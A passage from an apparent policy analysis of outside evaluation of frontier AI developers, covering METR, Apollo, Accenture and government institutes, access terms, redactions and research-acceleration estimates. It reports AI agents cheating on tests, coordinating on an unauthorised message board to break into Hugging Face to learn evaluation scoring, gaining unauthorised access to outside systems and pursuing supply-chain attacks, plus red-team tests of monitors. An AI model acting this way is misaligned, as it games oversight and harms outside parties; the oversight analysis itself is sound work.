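Anthropic's reason for redacting deserves some weight, because if the evidence would help competitors build dangerous models faster, publishing it could add to the risk that METR was there to assess. But the same reason could be given for ordinary commercial secrecy, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides which kind of information it is withholding. A second outside body with permission to read the full version could check that decision without publishing anything.

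### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess the four claims about subversion that Apollo had proposed earlier. The team will write one report on the training claim and another on the other three. OpenAI will give the team access to researchers, training data, monitoring systems and selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved partway through training. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any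 redactions affect its conclusions.

Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was down for a week in August, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish what its own staff say.

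If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The clause would be much worse if OpenAI could refuse in secret, because readers would not know that it had been asked and had chosen not to answer. METR's pilot instead allowed a silent exit, which readers would not learn about. This small difference in drafting probably matters more than another few weeks of access.

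METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can study saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and the monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors. METR's *Updates* describes an earlier test, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, with results published in October.

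Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different arrangement. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, and it will publish what it learns as the work goes on. This looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. The work may be very good, but an adviser who helps a team fix its training runs is poorly placed to tell the public afterwards whether the runs were safe.

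Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The company presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

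The disagreement is about what employee-level access means. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access needed for an agreed project. Few employees can see everything in a large company either, and narrow access limits the damage from a leak. But an employee who hears about something odd in another team can ask about it. An evaluator whose agreement covers one training run can't follow a problem into the next, and the most worrying problems may be ones that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Mowshowitz seems to be right on the plain meaning of the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, though, so it could still expand access to match the pledge.

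### The agreements side by side

All these arrangements have the same result on the last of the five tests of independence, because the developer keeps the decision about its models and the evaluator's verdict doesn't bind it. Their results on the other four tests vary more.

| Agreement | Who selected the evaluator | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | METR ran it; each company chose whether to join and stay | METR took no payment | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | No company approval of the report; each company approved its own non-public information; silent exit |
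| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic | METR took no payment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's research acceleration assessment, August to October 2026 | Anthropic | No payment; free use of models | Interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say that it had |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Comparable to an employee's | No reporting standard at the time of the announcement |
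| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, staff | OpenAI can request redactions; staff conversations need attestation or independent proof |

The way developers select evaluators has changed least. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters. Both companies have chosen serious organisations so far.

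None of the rows covers urgent findings. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and a right to publish at the end is not much use if evaluators discover in the second week that a model has been disabling its monitors. Amodei's pledge makes evaluators responsible for reporting incidents, but the passage does not name anyone to receive the reports. An agreement could list the recipients in advance, starting with the head of safety, then the board, then a government institute, with a deadline for each. Without such a list, an evaluator who finds something alarming has to choose between raising it privately with the company and risking a breach of confidentiality.

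### Payment in cash, tokens and contracts

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept model access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models. METR says it is funded by donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses any that remain. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could displease a developer and still pay its staff.

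Gyges objects that the tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. But an evaluator has to use a model to test it, and if METR bought the tokens, it would be paying the company it was investigating. In the assessment at Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. The objection is stronger for the rest of METR's work, because METR says it also uses tokens from developers for research and engineering. That is a subsidy, and METR would be worse off if a developer withdrew it. A developer could reduce this dependence by promising a fixed allowance for several years, whatever the evaluator publishes.

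Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. These investors are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor in AI safety, which had funded a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. The link is fairly indirect, but it shows how hard it is to find money for AI safety that has no connection with the AI industry.

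The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the testing of models and safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. The announcement describes this as investment in the field, which is different from a fee for a verdict.

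But Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic had earlier announced that they would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design Claude-based products for business customers. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading companies to use the models it evaluates. If it found Claude unsafe, it could lose Anthropic as an evaluation client and upset customers to whom it had recommended Claude.

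Accenture therefore seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other business with the developer, while METR meets it apart from the tokens. But unlike METR, Accenture has enough people to do the job at scale. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that the field has no standards for access and reporting and no settled system of funding.

According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence. But any evaluator that is a private company may want to sell itself, and the most likely buyers are the developers it assesses. Banning developers from acquiring an evaluator for a few years after it assesses them would deal with this.

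### Standards for access and independence

Several groups have tried to set minimum terms for these agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which predates the Forum's letter on embedding, sets them for access, transparency and independence in third-party evaluations. An evaluator can cite the standard when a developer proposes weaker terms, and a reader can ask whether a given report met it. It has no legal force, so it works only if evaluators are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet it.

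Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, whose paper on access for dangerous capability evaluations came up earlier, wanted a common vocabulary. They separate three things that people tend to run together: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does.
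- **AL2** is grey-box access, which opens up part of the model's workings, with substantial information.
- **AL3** is white-box access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information.

More access mainly reduces false negatives, where an evaluator misses a model's dangerous ability. It also creates more work and more ways for secrets to leak. The access levels would help most in clarifying vague phrases like "deep access". METR's pilot, which included access to raw chains of thought and company information, probably belongs near the middle level.

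Embedded assessments don't fit the scale well, because they examine a company as much as a model. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals might never learn that staff routinely ignore alarms from the model's monitors, while one who attends every safety meeting might be unable to run experiments on the model.

AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026, has proposed a separate set of four AI Assurance Levels. It argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot in which Google, whose model was being tested, "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protection is unusual because most confidentiality terms protect the developer's secrets. A developer that sees the prompts could train its next model to answer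 them well, which would make the test worthless. Staff at Google DeepMind expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges answers no to the question in the essay's title. The essay's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would usually have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail such a test and makes the sensible suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little.

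Gyges also complains that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, against thousands at Anthropic. The research acceleration assessment supports this complaint. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. That is enough to study one question properly but far too little to monitor a whole company. By the same calculation, Apollo's work at OpenAI would amount to at most two years of one person's work, if all six people work full time.

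Amodei accurately cites bank supervision as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees. The comparison is misleading in one way, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in calling it a malicious lie. Anthropic makes a more modest claim for embedded evaluators in the Accenture announcement, where it says that they make its accountability "more verifiable" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

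METR's record also counts against the idea that its staff are too friendly to criticise Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 report. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. We can't infer from one case what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major release.

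Pressure on METR works partly through its own rules, because it has to reassure developers that it can keep secrets. METR has published parts of its policy for doing this. Staff use animal codenames for unreleased models. They may not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements about what a company can or can't do. The policy lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake, because it reveals information by exclusion. Each rule is sensible for an organisation that several rival companies let into their offices. But together the rules mean that when a developer releases a model without a METR report, the public may never learn whether METR was busy or the developer refused.

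Gyges's last and, according to the essay, least important objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. This may be the most important one, because if true it makes the others worse. A small evaluator could hire more people, and one with social ties could assign different staff, but neither change would help if the company could end the work the day before an awkward finding. A developer that wants to keep the right to end an assessment could at least agree to give notice and let the evaluator announce the termination and publish its findings to date.

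## What outside evaluators found and whether it changed decisions

Under all of these agreements, a developer can proceed whatever an evaluator finds. The fullest public record of what happens in practice concerns the question of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, new models may arrive too fast for safety work and outside oversight to keep up. METR published criticism of Anthropic's answer in May 2026 and again in November.

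### A miscounted survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are known to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. The more basic problem was that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

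METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This evidence came after the model's release. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

This criticism affected the report more than the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the report with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. A review in March had a similar effect. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the company revised it within three weeks. Customers were already using Opus 4.6 by then, so neither review could have affected its release.

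### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered the models the company had by mid-July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products.

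In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 matters because it appears in an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating that research rather than, say, a faster increase in computing power.

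METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

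Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such measurement. Suppose the best estimate is 1.95 and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true value is above 2 is then about 43%. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a much lower chance. Anthropic had told METR about this doubt but left it out of its public statement.

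In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to give notice while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's position had moved by then, though not as far as METR's. Anthropic wrote in the securities filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

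It is hard to say who is right, partly because Anthropic had recently changed the threshold. The August report lists the new version among its policy changes, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company had replaced simpler definitions with more specific ones. Even with a precise definition, somebody still has to decide which period counts as "before AI contributed much", and choosing a slower period as the baseline makes the threshold easier to reach.

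METR published its view sixteen weeks after the date of the models it was judging. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months. A warning that outsiders can confirm only four months later gives little advance notice.

### Eleven weeks of research at Anthropic

METR published the review alongside a much larger study of the same question, for which its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied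 on scores Anthropic had recorded.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was a loss because a company whose research is speeding up needs its safety work to speed up too, and measuring the computing power given to safety is one of the few ways to see whether it has.

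Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. There were several other estimates of "acceleration" at Anthropic, some of which measure different things. One METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used public data and started from Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

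| What became faster | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' own work | About 12 times | Informal polls on Slack in October 2026 |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | Kwa's economic models, for spring 2026 |
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis |
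| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's alternative analyses |
| Benchmark scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR's comparison |
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Overall judgement, including redacted evidence |

The polls gave the largest number but are the weakest evidence. Employees voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very rough. The result also doesn't measure how much sooner an experiment finishes. If an experiment takes two days to write and four days to run, writing it twelve times faster cuts the total from six days to a little over four. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Some of the extra experiments will lead nowhere.

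The benchmark estimate looks more solid but depends on many choices. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

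An acceleration of 1.1 would be unremarkable, so the benchmark scores alone can't justify METR's conclusion. Much of METR's confidence must have come from the other evidence it saw.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

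Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Their finding is a little more believable because they had to change their minds to reach it.

### What Anthropic redacted

The redactions that removed most of METR's best evidence covered intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Publishing it would therefore not have settled the matter, but other experts could have interpreted it themselves.

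Readers could still check some of the work by seeing how the benchmark estimate changed under different assumptions and by comparing METR's conclusion with the wording of Anthropic's threshold. METR also included scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos class, and otherwise continued as before. With the unreleased models included, a lasting acceleration fits better. But readers have to take the unreleased models' scores on trust, since nobody outside Anthropic can run those models.

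The redacted details about bottlenecks matter most for what happens next. The doubled pace of research may not last if computing power or good ideas are about to run short, but it could double again if there is no bottleneck. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That may well be correct, but readers can do very little to test it while the details are redacted.

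Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

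METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for both disclosures, but they also show why it is uncomfortable for an evaluator to have to ask others to trust its judgement.

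The headline finding spread without most of its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and endorses another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee that read the report in private could at least judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, without giving the details to competitors.

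### A document, a model and four companies

METR's October review covered the misalignment section of the same August report, in which Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued there, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that it would probably catch most of the harmful behaviour that remained. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report, so they could judge whether these claims were consistent and supported by the evidence in the document, but could not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic redacted nothing, so readers got the evaluators' complete reasoning about fairly limited evidence.

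METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but could not reliably measure its capabilities, because the model cheated on the tests. METR published a summary of the evaluation on 26 June 2026, when the US government was approving the model's early customers.

A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, perhaps by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Suppose it completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 30 more. Counting the cheating as failure gives a score of 50%, which may be too low because the model might have managed some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success gives 80%, which may be too high. Removing the 30 tasks doesn't help much either, because a model probably cheats more on tasks it finds difficult.

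The evaluation found that the model cheated on tests, which matters because it may take the same shortcuts in real work. But METR could not make OpenAI wait for a better measurement, and OpenAI launched the model widely in July.

METR's pilot at four companies in February and March was not tied to a release decision, because METR designed it to assess companies and to be repeated at intervals. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", its term for agents running without permission, but could not have made one highly robust against attempts to detect it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

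In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI on what METR calls a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation rather than to steal the answers.

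The break-in suggests that METR was at least roughly right in the spring, because a large group of agents did coordinate without permission. Whether OpenAI ignored METR is unclear, because the public doesn't know what OpenAI did with its private report from the pilot. It may have fixed other weaknesses and missed this one.

The inquiry's effect is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but a break-in by its own models gave it plenty of reason to do that without METR. The findings did reach the US Senate, which could act on them, when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

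Investigations like this depend on what employees are willing to say. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and they denied it. A company is entitled to punish leaks, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Either way, other OpenAI employees now have a reason to say less to METR, even in interviews the company has approved. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for discussing it.

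### Whether any release changed

The clearest example is still SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which led to an updated version of the model. SecureBio had the advantage of quickly finding a narrow problem that OpenAI could fix without a long delay, so nobody had to decide whether to cancel a launch.

None of METR's engagements in 2026 is known to have delayed or stopped a release. The government asked for the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

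Most of METR's work came at the wrong time to affect a launch. It reviewed the February and August risk reports after Anthropic had written them, and investigated the Hugging Face break-in after it had happened. Some of this timing is deliberate. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. An evaluator who believes this will spend more time on how companies use their models internally, and will have few delayed launches to cite as evidence of its influence.

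Outside scrutiny did have other effects. The tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. METR also made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on its gpt-oss models and published details of how the company followed up.

METR's involvement helped uncover an incident before METR had evaluated anything. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

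Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic, not METR, noticed the missing transcripts, but it might have taken much longer to do so if it had not been preparing files for someone else to read. This benefit came from having to hand over the evidence, and it would have been the same if METR's verdict had been entirely favourable.

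### Why these cases do not give a rate

These cases cannot show how often an outside finding changes a developer's decision, and more cases of the same kind would not help much.

There are too few findings to show how often outside evaluators change decisions. If one of eight findings changed a release, and the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from less than 1% to about 53%. Findings might almost never change a release, or might do so about half the time.

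The developers also chose these cases, so the sample is not random. Suppose that half of all releases are close calls, and that an outside finding would change the decision in 30% of these but only 2% of the others. Outside findings would then change 16% of decisions across all releases. The observed rate would be about 5% if developers mostly invited evaluators when they felt comfortable and only one evaluated release in ten was a close call, but about 27% if they mostly did so when worried and nine in ten were close calls. Developers probably do some of both, and nobody outside can work out the mixture.

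Developers also choose how well to cooperate. METR said that its practices when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025 would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. The companies that have given METR access so far may be the ones with the least reason to game a review.

Evaluators can influence a company without leaving evidence of it. A company that expects an evaluator in March may fix its worst problems in February, so the evaluator finds little and appears to have changed nothing. The missing transcripts are a rare case in which a company itself described this kind of effect. A developer may also credit an evaluator with a change it had already planned, since that makes both of them look good.

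A better record would be fairly easy to keep. For each major model, a developer could publish which evaluators it had approached, which had asked for access and been refused, when each delivered its findings, and what the developer had planned to do before seeing them. The plan is the most important item, and the developer would have to write it down before the findings arrived. Evaluators could keep a matching list. METR's confidentiality rules currently discourage it from confirming that it lacks access to something, so developers would first have to give it permission to do so.

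## Testing by government institutes

A government institute seems to make a better certifier than a private evaluator because it does not depend on fees from developers and can draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. But the British and American institutes, like METR, see an unreleased model only if its developer provides it, and neither institute can stop a release. During 2026 the White House also influenced which institute saw a model first and what the American institute could publish.

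### How a test before release works

The UK AI Security Institute dates from 2023 and belongs to the government's science and technology department. The AI Security Institute reports having studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. A test before release goes roughly like this:

1. The developer offers the model. No British law obliges it to. In the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has separate partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.
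2. The institute runs its tests. They cover hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of the model's safeguards, and whether the model acts against people's intentions.
3. The developer receives the findings, and may fix weaknesses and describe them in its system card. Other parts of government can use the results, and the institute publishes some of them.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model.

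For example, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether the model, when asked only to complete a hacking exercise, would also attack systems outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment so that no attack could reach anyone, and the testers switched off OpenAI's filters to see what the model would attempt. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside systems more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI unveiled the model, according to the date given in Mathrubhumi (2026).

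The institute had good reason to simulate, because in one of its own routine tests AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Outside testing adds risk because each extra tester is another place from which a dangerous model can do damage.

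CAISI, the American centre, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in 2025, with a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers, as SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, reported at the time. In September 2026 President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports, and the centre then became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

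CAISI's tests follow much the same steps as the British ones, and the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. CAISI has no statute of its own. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year, while the British institute has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff.

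Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence than it seems because CAISI may have reported problems privately, but outsiders have very little information about what it contributed.

### The executive order and the framework nobody has seen

The American arrangements changed on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives the main job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

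A developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days more loosely, as coming before public release rather than this limited release. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI.

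The section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticised the order for leaving release decisions to the companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) placed more emphasis on what the order establishes, calling it "voluntary in form" but the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment.

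Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, which supported the law firm's view that the word "voluntary" leaves out things developers need to know. Fortune (2026) reported that the order relied on export controls and covered even foreign nationals inside the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, which, by Anthropic's account, cited "national security authorities". A second law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

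The US government can therefore take a model off the market, but the power it uses has no formal connection to its testing. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence. It also describes CAISI's part in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6 as peripheral. CAISI was separate from the body with the authority to restrict models, as many reformers want, but that body did not have to consider CAISI's evidence.

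The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August. An official said it had met the order's deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By September, organisations on the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework to be published.

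Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them and escape the "covered" label. But that risk doesn't explain why the government would also hide the procedure. A developer's customers cannot tell whether the developer has taken part or, if it has, what passing means.

### Limits on CAISI

CAISI was losing people and its freedom to publish while the framework took shape. In April the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

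In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The next leader, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

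Members of both parties objected. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the leadership changes, the missing web page and the blocked reports.

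During the pause, NIST still posted assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with the British institute, Kimi K3. It also published draft guidance for other evaluators. Khanna complained that even the assessments of Chinese models had stopped covering propaganda and censorship.

So the pause seems to have mainly affected American models. A CAISI report on an American model could influence an upcoming release. Anyone can already download the Chinese models, so a published assessment of one mostly serves to warn people about it.

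### Who tests first

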